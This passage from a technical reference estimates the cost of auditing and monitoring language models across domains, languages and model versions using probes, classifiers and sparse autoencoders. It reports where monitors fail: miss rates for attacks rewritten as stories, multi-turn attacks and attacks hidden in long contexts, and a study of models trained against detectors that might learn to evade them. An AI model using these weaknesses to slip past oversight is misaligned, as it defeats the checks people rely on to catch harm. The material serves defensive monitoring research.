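For the same assurance about each domain, the auditor needs 3/p transcripts from every one, or 3K/p in total. Even that is too few for a statement about all 100 domains at once. Each test has a 5% chance of passing a domain that is right at the limit, so if all 100 were at the limit, about five would pass by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests:

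$$n_{\text{total}} = \frac{K\,\ln(K/0.05)}{p}$$

With K = 100, this comes to 7.6/p per domain, about 2.5 times the uncorrected figure. The prices below assume 20,000 tokens per transcript and Claude Opus 4.7 as the reader.

| What a clean sample shows | Transcripts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The average rate is below one in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 |
| The rate in any one chosen domain is below one in 1,000 | 300,000 | $30,000 |
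| The rate in all 100 domains is below one in 1,000 | 760,000 | $76,000 |

Reading the largest sample with a monitor the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 0.015% of that model's training compute. This is still a small share, but the compute needed grows slightly faster than the number of domains, while checking the average takes the same amount however many domains there are.

Uneven traffic makes random sampling impractical for small domains. If a domain has 0.01% of the traffic, the auditor would need about 30 million random transcripts to get 3,000 from it. Sampling by language or customer account avoids this problem if the records include those labels.

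Testing every combination of language and subject adds more to the cost. Twenty languages and fifty subjects make 1,000 pairs, which require 9.9 million transcripts under the corrected formula, or about $990,000. If language and subject affect the result separately, the auditor can instead test 70 groups, one for each language and each subject, for about $51,000.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, offer some evidence on whether this shortcut is safe. They collected 1.9 million answers to 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, from 61 configurations of commercial models. They then fitted a statistical model of the chance that model $j$ safely refuses prompt $i$ in language $L$:

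$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's general robustness, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. The prompt has difficulty $\beta_i$, the language adds $\gamma_L$, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any further difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, and $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. If $\tau_{iL}$ were always zero, there would be no need to test every prompt in every language.

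Much of the pattern carries over. The fitted model predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.940, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and with 0.875 for a language that was not in the data used to fit it. But the prompts with large values of $\tau$ clustered in physical harms, such as theft and weapons, and in lower-resource languages, which have little text available for training. An auditor who skips the pairs would therefore miss some of the worst places to have a gap.

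Running each prompt several times also adds to the cost. The researchers took ten answers per prompt because the answers varied so much, most of all in low-resource languages.

### Google DeepMind's probes on unfamiliar inputs

The most detailed test of how well probes work under new conditions is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026. The team trained probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, using only 3,175 examples. All but 41 were short prompts.

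The next tests used ordinary traffic from a different Google product, all of it coding requests. Some attacks took place over several turns, and others were placed within up to a million tokens of code. The team also used known jailbreaks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories. To test for false alarms, they included "hard negatives", legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

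Length broke the simplest designs. A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%. The team's MultiMax design avoids averaging altogether:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{v}_h^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j$$

A small neural network first transforms the activations for each token $j$ into $\mathbf{y}_j$. Each of the $H$ heads then scores every token along its own learned direction $\mathbf{v}_h$ and keeps only the highest score, so harmless text can't dilute it. This cut the share of long attacks missed to 0.4%, but it also flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, probably because a million tokens give each head a million chances to produce a high score. As a compromise, the team selected a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps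 the highest average.

| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
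| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive, mostly because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. That may still be affordable for one small probe, but it is much more of a burden for a team that trains each design from 100 random starting points, or that uses an automated search to try about 2,500 designs, as this one did. The search found a probe with a weighted error of 2.53% without training it on long prompts.

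The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The researchers write that one of their probes outperformed every Gemini model, but in their main results that probe scored 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro. The ranking depends on the weights, though. When the researchers counted missed attacks a fifth as heavily, the selected probe scored 0.88% and Flash 1.32%. The best probes seem to come close to Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost.

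Combining the probe and Flash in a cascade gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. The probe decides the clear cases and passes those with middling scores to Flash. The paper gives two figures, 8% and about 3%, for the share of queries that its best cascade passes on.

None of these monitors was close to dependable against attackers. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%. Some of the tests were also small. The false-alarm rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so there were apparently only 61 of these conversations. Even no false alarms in 61 conversations would show only that the true rate is below about 5%.

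### Probes in other languages and fields

How well a probe transfers to another language depends heavily on how hard the test is. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 languages, in which a probe built from high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages almost as well as in English. But the models' own refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%, so they apparently still detected the harm but acted on it less often.

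Earlier tests of this kind used harmless prompts that were nothing like the harmful ones. The new study tested an English-trained probe in nine other languages and added harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probe's AUROC fell by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages but by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones. At that rate, a probe that scored 0.95 in English would score between 0.53 and 0.75 in a low-resource language, where random guessing scores 0.5.

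More training data didn't help in the one direct test here. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained a harm probe on ten languages, including Georgian, Tamil and Yoruba, with 6,000 examples from each. Averaged over four model families, AUROC fell by 0.006; it rose by 0.033 in one family and fell in the other three. An auditor who paid for those 60,000 examples would have seen no improvement on average. The problem may lie in how the models represent those languages, or in the test itself, and an auditor can't tell in advance whether more data will help.

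A change of subject can be just as damaging. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard probe trained on one collection of mathematics problems, MATH, scored an AUROC of only 0.630 on another, GSM8K, with the same underlying model. A probe that represents each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples scored 0.753. This method did not improve probes that imitate a safety classifier.

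Small amounts of local data sometimes help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues found that their high-stakes probe improved with just 32 local examples, and that with more it could beat a prompted model with 70 billion parameters. Their synthetic training data still helped when they had 256 local examples. Without local data, the probe did worse than almost every language model they tried on a mental-health dataset, and they don't know why. It also rated a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency", a mistake that a building-safety company would presumably see often.

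The change from single messages to conversations also matters. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI used an older version of GPT-4o to test how well probes for harassment and violence transferred from English to other languages, and between single messages and multi-turn chats. Asking the model about the harm before reading its activations generally helped the probes transfer. Probes built on sparse autoencoders transferred poorly from English to other languages, so an auditor who paid for an autoencoder to improve monitoring could lose some of the benefit outside English.

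### Dictionaries for a language or a specialist field

Dictionaries also lose accuracy outside their training text, but for them extra data has worked well. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B on educational web pages. They then froze it and trained a second, much smaller SAE for each domain to predict the first one's error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activations and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the first SAE's reconstruction of them. The auditor adds the two SAEs' outputs together. Each domain SAE had 1,024 latents and was trained on a billion tokens.

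| Text | Variation explained by the general SAE | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| German | 55.9% | 73.3% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| Japanese | 34.8% | 69.5% |

The original SAE explained 71.9% of the variation on general text, and the additions hardly changed that. Retraining the whole SAE on Russian raised the Russian figure to 82.9% but lowered the general one to 51.7%. With three additions used together, the SAE explained 71.4% of the variation in Russian and 71.3% on general text, but nobody has tried combining a hundred.

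Adding domains takes little compute. Capturing a billion tokens takes about 0.001% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute, and training 1,024 latents on one layer adds very little, so additions for 100 domains would take around 0.1%. Getting enough text may be harder. Additions trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced the variation explained on general text by up to 31%, and this interference became negligible only after about 200 million tokens. An auditor can easily find that much Russian text, but may struggle to find that much in Yoruba or in one company's engineering reports.

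Some dictionaries may work in a new language without being adapted. A public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B explained 65.7% of the variation in the model's activations on Russian text and 67.2% on general text, a gap of 1.5 points. Testing a dictionary in each language before adapting it could save most of the cost of adaptation.

Another option is to give up general coverage. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens in total. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variation than Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the same models. They also had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, while the paper's examples from a Gemma Scope dictionary include latents for "a" and "an" and for the word "often".

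The medical SAE had an easier task because it only had to represent medical text, and training it took very little compute. With 131,000 latents on every layer of Gemma 2 9B, a hundred such dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens each would take about 0.3% of that model's training compute, compared with 0.4% for one general set trained on 8 billion tokens. But the auditor has to know which dictionary to use. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in order to deceive someone, the audit has to cover both medicine and deception, and a medical dictionary may have no latent for deception.

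### Why a new kind of harm costs more than a new topic

A cyberattack monitor that moves from English to German still has to detect the same thing. If the developer also wants to detect financial fraud, somebody has to decide what counts as fraud, collect examples and near misses, choose a threshold, and pay people to try to evade the new monitor. McKenzie and colleagues call deciding what to monitor and preparing the data for each concept a significant practical challenge, because an overlooked concept becomes a blind spot.

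Most of this cost is for people's time. Suppose experts spend 80 hours writing the policy and two minutes labelling each of 3,175 examples, the size of Google DeepMind's training set, and the new monitor gets 1,736 hours of attack testing, as Anthropic's final weapons classifier did. The total is about 1,920 hours, or $192,000 at $100 an hour. For a new topic under an existing policy, labelling 256 local examples takes about nine hours and costs less than $900. The hourly rate and the times for policy and labelling are assumptions, and many harms wouldn't need as much attack testing as weapons do, but the gap between the two costs is so large that different figures would hardly change the comparison.

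Computing can be much cheaper. McKenzie and colleagues generated their whole synthetic dataset in about three hours and trained each probe in two hours or less on one A100. Their project cost about $7,000 in computing, including failed experiments.

Running many monitors at once is also cheap if they share their work. Tillman and Mossing compare two ways of asking a model about N kinds of harm. If the question comes before the conversation, the model has to read everything again for each one. If it comes afterwards, the model reads the conversation once and then N short questions. For a conversation of T tokens and questions of q tokens each, the totals are

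$$N(T+q) \quad\text{and}\quad T + Nq$$

Checking a 20,000-token conversation for 20 kinds of harm, with a 50-token question for each, takes 401,000 tokens if the model processes the conversation again for every question. It takes 21,000 if the model processes the conversation once and each question comes after it. Putting the question after the text improved the probes almost as much as putting it both before and after.

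### The queue for human reviewers

Every new monitor brings its own false alarms. If each of N monitors wrongly flags a share f of conversations and their mistakes are independent, the combined rate is

$$1-(1-f)^N \approx Nf$$

The service from earlier sections has about 240 million conversations a day. We assume that each of its monitors flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, and that a reviewer needs five minutes per case and works eight hours a day.

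| Monitors | False alarms per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 600,000 | 6,200 |
| 20 | 2.4 million | 25,000 |

If one conversation in a million involves real harm, reviewers using 20 monitors would find about one real case for every 10,000 false alarms.

In practice, a second stage would clear most of the cases before they reached human reviewers. But a team of 100 reviewers can read only 9,600 cases a day, so the whole system's combined false-alarm rate must stay below 0.004%. Split over 20 kinds of harm, that is about two in a million each. To show that one monitor meets this limit, the developer needs to run it on about 1.5 million harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

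Customers also differ in how many false alarms they cause. At the threshold Google DeepMind chose, its selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of legitimate security questions. Flash flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. A security firm that sent 10,000 such questions a day would trigger about 670 false alarms with the probe and 1,400 with Flash, while a software company sending as many ordinary coding prompts would trigger 70 or fewer. A separate threshold for the security firm would leave fewer alarms to review, but it would also miss more attacks from the kind of account an attacker might want to use.

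Judging a flagged case takes knowledge of the field, so reviewers aren't interchangeable. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the problem of reviewing flags to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, miss important ones and often burn out. If 100 specialised domains each produce ten flags a day, reviewing them at about five minutes each takes 83 hours, which is a day's work for ten or eleven full-time people. That few people are unlikely to know all 100 fields, so the company has to pay for experts who are on call but mostly idle.

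They suggest monitoring according to risk. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less scrutiny than one that checks loan applications for compliance. If only 10 of the 100 domains are high-risk and need full assurance, the corrected sample falls from 760,000 transcripts to about 53,000. The saving depends on classifying each domain's risk correctly.

### Can one general monitor cover everything?

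One objection is that a large language model already knows many languages and subjects, so one monitor could cover them without further development. There is good evidence for this. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error in Google DeepMind's main comparison, using one fixed prompt and no training for the task. *CREST* (2025) describes a much smaller multilingual safety classifier that outperformed its competitors in French, Italian and Portuguese without training on any of those languages.

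A probe can sometimes work on new kinds of prompts without being retrained. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has mixed up which fact belongs to which person or thing in its prompt. On all six models, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interference changed. With two changes at once, it did better on five.

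Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that models refuse different harms largely through one shared mechanism, which suggests that a general monitor doesn't have to learn dozens of unrelated things. They also found that models aren't always most vulnerable in low-resource languages. Of the 61 configurations they tested, 22 were most vulnerable in English, including all 16 versions of Grok, and failure to understand the other languages explained very little of this. These results concern the models' own refusals, so they support the case for general monitors only indirectly.

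The evidence is weaker where the differences between domains are large. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 safety classifiers across eight domains and found that they specialised. For example, two versions of IBM's Granite Guardian did consistently well in human resources, finance and education, which tend to use formal language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another multilingual classifier, warns that a classifier can score well in English but much worse in other languages simply because nobody exercised its decision boundary in them. CREST's three untrained languages are all high-resource European ones, where even the English-trained probes did well.

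So a general monitor can remove much of the cost of building monitors, but an auditor still has to test it in each domain to find where it fails. *Poly-Guard* found that performance was consistent across the subdomains within each domain, so an auditor may be able to test "finance" once instead of testing mortgages and insurance separately.

A general monitor also costs more to run than a probe, which makes probes cheaper for busy services. Suppose that adapting a probe costs $1,000 per domain, or $100,000 for 100 domains, and that a small general monitor costs $0.10 per million tokens. The two cost the same after a trillion tokens. A service that handles 100 trillion tokens every three weeks reaches that point in about five hours, while a company that uses a billion tokens a month would take more than 80 years.

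## Reusing tools across model versions instead of rebuilding them

A company that has adapted its probes to a hundred domains has to check them all again when it updates the model. Further training changes the activations, so a tool that learned to read the old version may misread the new one. Tools that read text are less exposed. An external classifier or an auditing agent can judge a new model's replies much as it judged the old one's, although somebody should still test it on them. For probes and dictionaries, the cost depends on how much of the original work carries over. (Sums in this section without a named source were calculated for this reference.)

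Suppose a tool costs $B$ to build for the first version of a model, and a fraction $a$ of that to adapt to each later version. For $v$ versions, the bill is

$$B\,[1 + a(v-1)]$$

Dividing this total by the number of tokens that all the versions serve gives the cost per token. If the developer rebuilds the tool for every version ($a = 1$), the total for ten versions is $10B$. If adapting the tool costs a tenth as much as building it ($a = 0.1$), the total is $1.9B$.

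The table shows how this changes with the pace of releases. It assumes a company serves 100 trillion tokens every three weeks for two years, always with a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tool is a set of dictionaries that takes 1% of that model's training compute to build. Percentages are shares of the compute used to serve the tokens.

| New version every | Versions | Rebuilt each time | Adapted at a tenth of the cost |
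|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 2B (0.06%) | 1.1B (0.03%) |
| 6 months | 4 | 4B (0.11%) | 1.3B (0.04%) |
| 3 months | 8 | 8B (0.23%) | 1.7B (0.05%) |
| 1 month | 24 | 24B (0.68%) | 3.3B (0.09%) |

Traffic is the same in every row, so faster releases spread the cost of each build over fewer tokens. Going from yearly to monthly releases multiplies the cost per token by 12 for rebuilding, but only by three for adaptation. For a model with a hundredth of the traffic, the percentages in the last row would be 68% and 9%.

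Even when a tool needs no repair, the developer has to test it to find that out, so $a$ is never quite zero.

### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, and then train it further to follow instructions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested whether an SAE trained on the base model still works after this further training in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, then swapped the SAEs between versions. Inserting the base SAE's reconstruction into the chat model harmed its text prediction about as little as inserting the chat SAE's reconstruction.

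The swap failed on a small number of tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that opens a document and some line breaks. These made up about 0.2% of Mistral's tokens, but they caused errors elsewhere too, so the researchers left them out of most of their tests. They fixed the problem by training Mistral's base SAE on another 5 million tokens of activations from the chat model. The resulting SAE was about as accurate as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer active latents. Measured in tokens, $a$ was about 0.6%. At that rate, 24 versions would take $1.14B$ in total.

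The method failed on the original Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training. SAEs did not transfer between its base and chat versions. Comparing the two sets of weights takes very little compute, so a developer could use it as an early warning that SAEs may not transfer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise found that transfer depends on both the model and the fine-tuning. An SAE did poorly overall on a fine-tuned Gemma 2B, but some of its features may still have transferred. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, base SAEs worked almost as well as chat SAEs at every tested layer except the deepest.

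Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the repaired SAE's latents were as easy to interpret as a new one's. This matters because an SAE can preserve a model's general ability to predict text while losing the concept an auditor needs. Lieberum and colleagues found that base SAEs raised the Gemma 2 9B chat model's prediction loss almost as little as chat SAEs did, even though they reconstructed its activations less accurately. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses old features, and adds a few new ones that have little effect on its prediction of the next word.

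Refusal may be one of the concepts that a reused dictionary captures less accurately. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Gemma Scope's base dictionaries with versions trained further on chat data. Prediction loss was nearly the same for both, but the reconstructed refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true one for the chat dictionary and 0.86 for the base dictionary. By squared length, about 26% of the base dictionary's reconstruction was perpendicular to the true direction, compared with 4% of the chat dictionary's. The paper describes this difference as slight, but an auditor studying refusals would probably want to pay for the extra training.

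Google DeepMind now does this extra training routinely. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary as a copy of the matching base dictionary, then trained it on the chat model's own answers to real users' prompts. Every dictionary in the suite has a chat version, so training the chat versions from scratch would have roughly doubled the work.

They also built their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. Joining the single-layer dictionaries directly produced several latents for the same concept, so the team went through the layers in order and, for each latent it chose, excluded the most similar ones in later layers. It then started training with a high target for the number of active latents and lowered it over 50,000 steps. Many latents still pointed in roughly their original directions at the end, which suggests that the starting point was useful.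 McDougall and colleagues report that both kinds of reuse sped up training, but don't say by how much.

OpenAI has reused a dictionary without adapting it. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave more broadly, the company's researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's base model, then applied it to several versions that had been trained further. Keeping the dictionary fixed also makes changes easier to see, since any difference in how the latents activate must come from the model.

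### Updates that break a tool without warning

An outdated probe still produces a probability for every token, and only a test on labelled examples shows whether those probabilities are still reliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran such tests on probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals. The 2,520 cases covered two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and 12 kinds of update.

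Some updates only quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them. QLoRA does the same on top of a quantized model.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization alone | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
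| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

The decline also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information but in only 8% for refusals. Even when AUROC falls only slightly, a probe can miss many more cases at the strict thresholds that live monitoring requires. For the harmful-request probe, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the median share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate dropped by 10 percentage points.

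Repairs were cheap. Duan ran the old and new versions on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones. If $\phi'(x)$ is the new model's activation for input $x$ and $h$ is the old probe, the repaired probe is

$$h\big(A\,\phi'(x)\big)$$

Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair and this method fixed the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard. But the probes for personal information, which had degraded most, ended between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

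Every probe on the same layer can use the same map, so the compute needed to fit the map does not rise with the number of harms. Running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each would take about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.000004% of the training compute. A developer can also multiply a linear probe by the map in advance, so the repaired probe takes no more compute to run than the old one. The developer has to keep the old model, or its activations for those prompts.

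Developers can also refit the probe if they have kept the labelled examples. In Duan's tests, a refitted probe typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a harder test, in which researchers trained the model itself against detectors of harmful behaviour, so it might have learned to evade them. A new linear probe fitted to the same examples still separated harmful from harmless cases about as well as on the original model. However, some later layers became harder to probe when the researchers kept retraining the detector during fine-tuning.

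The labelled examples may be worth more than the probe. Refitting a probe like Alfano and colleagues' would mean running the new model over all the training text again, but the labels could be reused, and they may have cost more to produce.

Dictionaries are harder to repair because an auditor also needs each latent to keep its meaning. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) followed two small models through five generations, each trained only on text written by the one before. They compared these with models given the same amount of further training on real text. The original SAEs fitted each successive generation less well, especially in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. Training the SAEs a little more on each generation's activations removed most of the difference in reconstruction.

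In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, it did not restore the usefulness of single latents. A probe using all the latents still worked as well as on the comparison model, but a probe limited to the best one, two or five did not, because the information was spread over more latents.

A simplified linear SAE shows how this can happen. Let the columns of $W$ be the dictionary's directions, so that the SAE reconstructs activations by multiplying them by $WW^{\top}$. Rotating the directions by a matrix $Q$ gives

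$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

The reconstruction is exactly the same, but every latent now stands for a mixture of the old ones. Low reconstruction error therefore can't show that the old labels still apply.

Gupte and colleagues found no lasting damage of this kind in Gemma after they adapted the SAEs. Their set-up is harsher than most real updates, and by the fifth generation Pythia was far worse at predicting real text than its comparison model. Gupte and colleagues recommend trying to adapt an old SAE before replacing it, which seems sensible as long as the auditor then tests individual latents.

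The amortisation sum depends heavily on how many labels must be redone. By the earlier estimates, Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder would cost about $10,000 to train and $110,000 to label and test in full. If adapting it took 0.6% of the training cost but every label had to be redone, $a$ would be about 92%. If the auditor could retest just 1% of the labels and found that they still held, $a$ would be about 1%. The choice of which labels to retest could affect the total cost more than any saving in training.

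Making a model cheaper to run can also affect its dictionaries. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a public dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variation unexplained in the original model. Removing half of the model's weights with a method called Wanda raised this to 2.4%. Removing the half with the smallest values instead raised it to 7.7% and reduced the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5. Quantization hardly affected Duan's probes, but *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that it can damage SAE features even when the model predicts text as well as before, so a developer who checks only general performance would miss the damage.

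Auditors can also adapt the model to fit an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted a fixed SAE into a model and trained LoRA matrices to compensate for its errors. With 15 million tokens, this removed 30–55% of the extra prediction loss that the SAE caused. On Gemma 2 2B, it took 12 hours to reach losses that took between 37 and 243 hours to reach by training an SAE directly on the model's output. The drawback is that the auditor studies a slightly different model from the one people use.

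### Moving tools between different models

A developer that releases several sizes of a model might build a dictionary for the smallest and transfer it to the others. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with a pair of linear maps, which they call a stitch. One map, $P_{\downarrow}$, turns the large model's activations into an estimate of the small model's, and the other, $P_{\uparrow}$, goes back up. Placing the small model's SAE between them gives a new SAE for the large model with weights

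$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}P_{\downarrow}, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}' = P_{\uparrow}W_{\text{dec}}$$

The transferred SAE was much better than a random one, but not good enough to use directly. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the unexplained variation rose from 21% to 42%. Part of the problem is unavoidable because the small model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the large model's have 3,584, so the transferred dictionary can't represent about a third of the large model's dimensions.

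It worked better as a starting point for further training. On two small Pythia models, the researchers reached about 90% explained variation with 30–50% less compute than training from scratch, even after counting the compute used to fit the stitch. They assumed the activations were already on disk and somebody had already trained the small model's SAE. For small dictionaries, fitting the stitch took more compute than it saved.

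An older dictionary from the same model seems to be a much better starting point than one from a smaller relative. Kissane and colleagues needed only 0.6% as many tokens as training from scratch, while stitching from a smaller model still took at least half the work. The studies used different models and measures, but the gap is large.

The map has to preserve less to transfer a probe, because a probe uses only one direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, using linear maps fitted on neutral text with no labels for either concept. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. If the target's own probe had an AUROC of 0.95, for example, the transferred probe would have an AUROC between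 0.86 and 0.91.

Steering directions, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, transferred less well in 11 of the 12 pairs. But nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Chen, Merullo and colleagues transferred steering directions for switching the language of an answer, and these worked well for some languages and badly for others.

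Transferring a probe saves little compute, since fitting a new one takes little to begin with. Transfer could be useful when the labelled examples, such as real attempts to get help with weapons, are too sensitive to share. A company could then give another developer the probe without the examples, but the other developer would have to accept some loss of accuracy.

### Cheaper training when a rebuild is unavoidable

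Some updates change a model so much that adapting its existing dictionaries isn't enough, and an entirely new model needs its own. Two recent results reduce the cost of building new dictionaries.

Developers can record and store fewer activations by training an SAE on the same small set many times. As the section on dictionary size explained, Koriagin and colleagues found that this works almost as well as always using new activations, provided the set grows roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. For Llama 3.1 8B, training an SAE on 1.28 billion activations would require 10.5 terabytes of storage if they were all different. With reuse, a dictionary with 16,000 latents needed only 164 gigabytes, and one with 128,000 needed 1.3 terabytes. The savings recur with each release because the developer has to discard the old model's activations and record new ones.

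In each of these long runs, the smallest adequate stock of activations held about 1,200 per latent. This fits surprisingly well with Templeton and colleagues' rule that a concept tends to get its own latent if it appears at least once in about as many tokens as there are live latents. The rarest concepts the dictionary could hold would then appear about 1,200 times in the stock, close to the thousand examples assumed earlier for a billion-latent dictionary. The very large cost estimated there may therefore have been about right.

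The number of distinct activations needed also depends on the subject. With 32,000 latents, 40 million were enough for Python code, while mathematical text needed 80 million to come equally close to the best result. A developer building a dictionary for a specialist field should therefore run a small test first to estimate how many it needs.

The saving in compute is often smaller than the saving in storage. If capturing an activation costs $C_{\text{gen}}$, training on it once costs $C_{\text{SAE}}$, and the SAE sees $N$ activations of which $U$ are distinct, the total falls by a factor of

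$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

When every layer has a dictionary with an expansion factor of 32, using each activation 16 times saves only about 5%, far less than in the earlier single-layer example. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

The other approach is to train with fewer bits per number. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* reports fitting an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single H100, alongside Gemma 2 2B, the model whose activations the SAE was learning from. Goodfire stored the two running averages for each weight at 8 bits instead of 32, and the weights at 16. In a comparison using 262,144 latents, this cut memory use from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes and made each training step 1.4 times as fast. Recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them roughly halved memory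 use again but made steps 30–40% slower.

At the million-latent size, each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds. If such a dictionary also needs about 1,200 activations per latent, training it would take just under three days and cost about $140 at $2 per GPU-hour. But this estimate covers only one layer of a small model. Goodfire ran only 200 steps with a million latents, enough to show that the training fits on the hardware but not that the dictionary would be good, and measured quality only up to 524,288 latents.

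The low-precision SAEs also had a fault that did not show up in the usual tests. Using 8-bit averages made no detectable difference on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, but the reconstruction error on the tokens that open a sequence was 23 times as high as with full precision. Those tokens have unusually large activations, and similar tokens caused the failures in Kissane and colleagues' base-to-chat tests. Goodfire mostly fixed the problem by rounding each number up or down at random, with the probabilities set so that the result is correct on average. This reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level and added 1.6% to the training time.

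With JumpReLU-style thresholds, 8-bit averages caused a different error. The SAE had 70 active latents per token instead of 17, and the training loss didn't show it. Keeping full precision for the thresholds alone largely corrected this in a short test. Both faults are easy to avoid if a team knows to look for them.

### Who shares the cost of building

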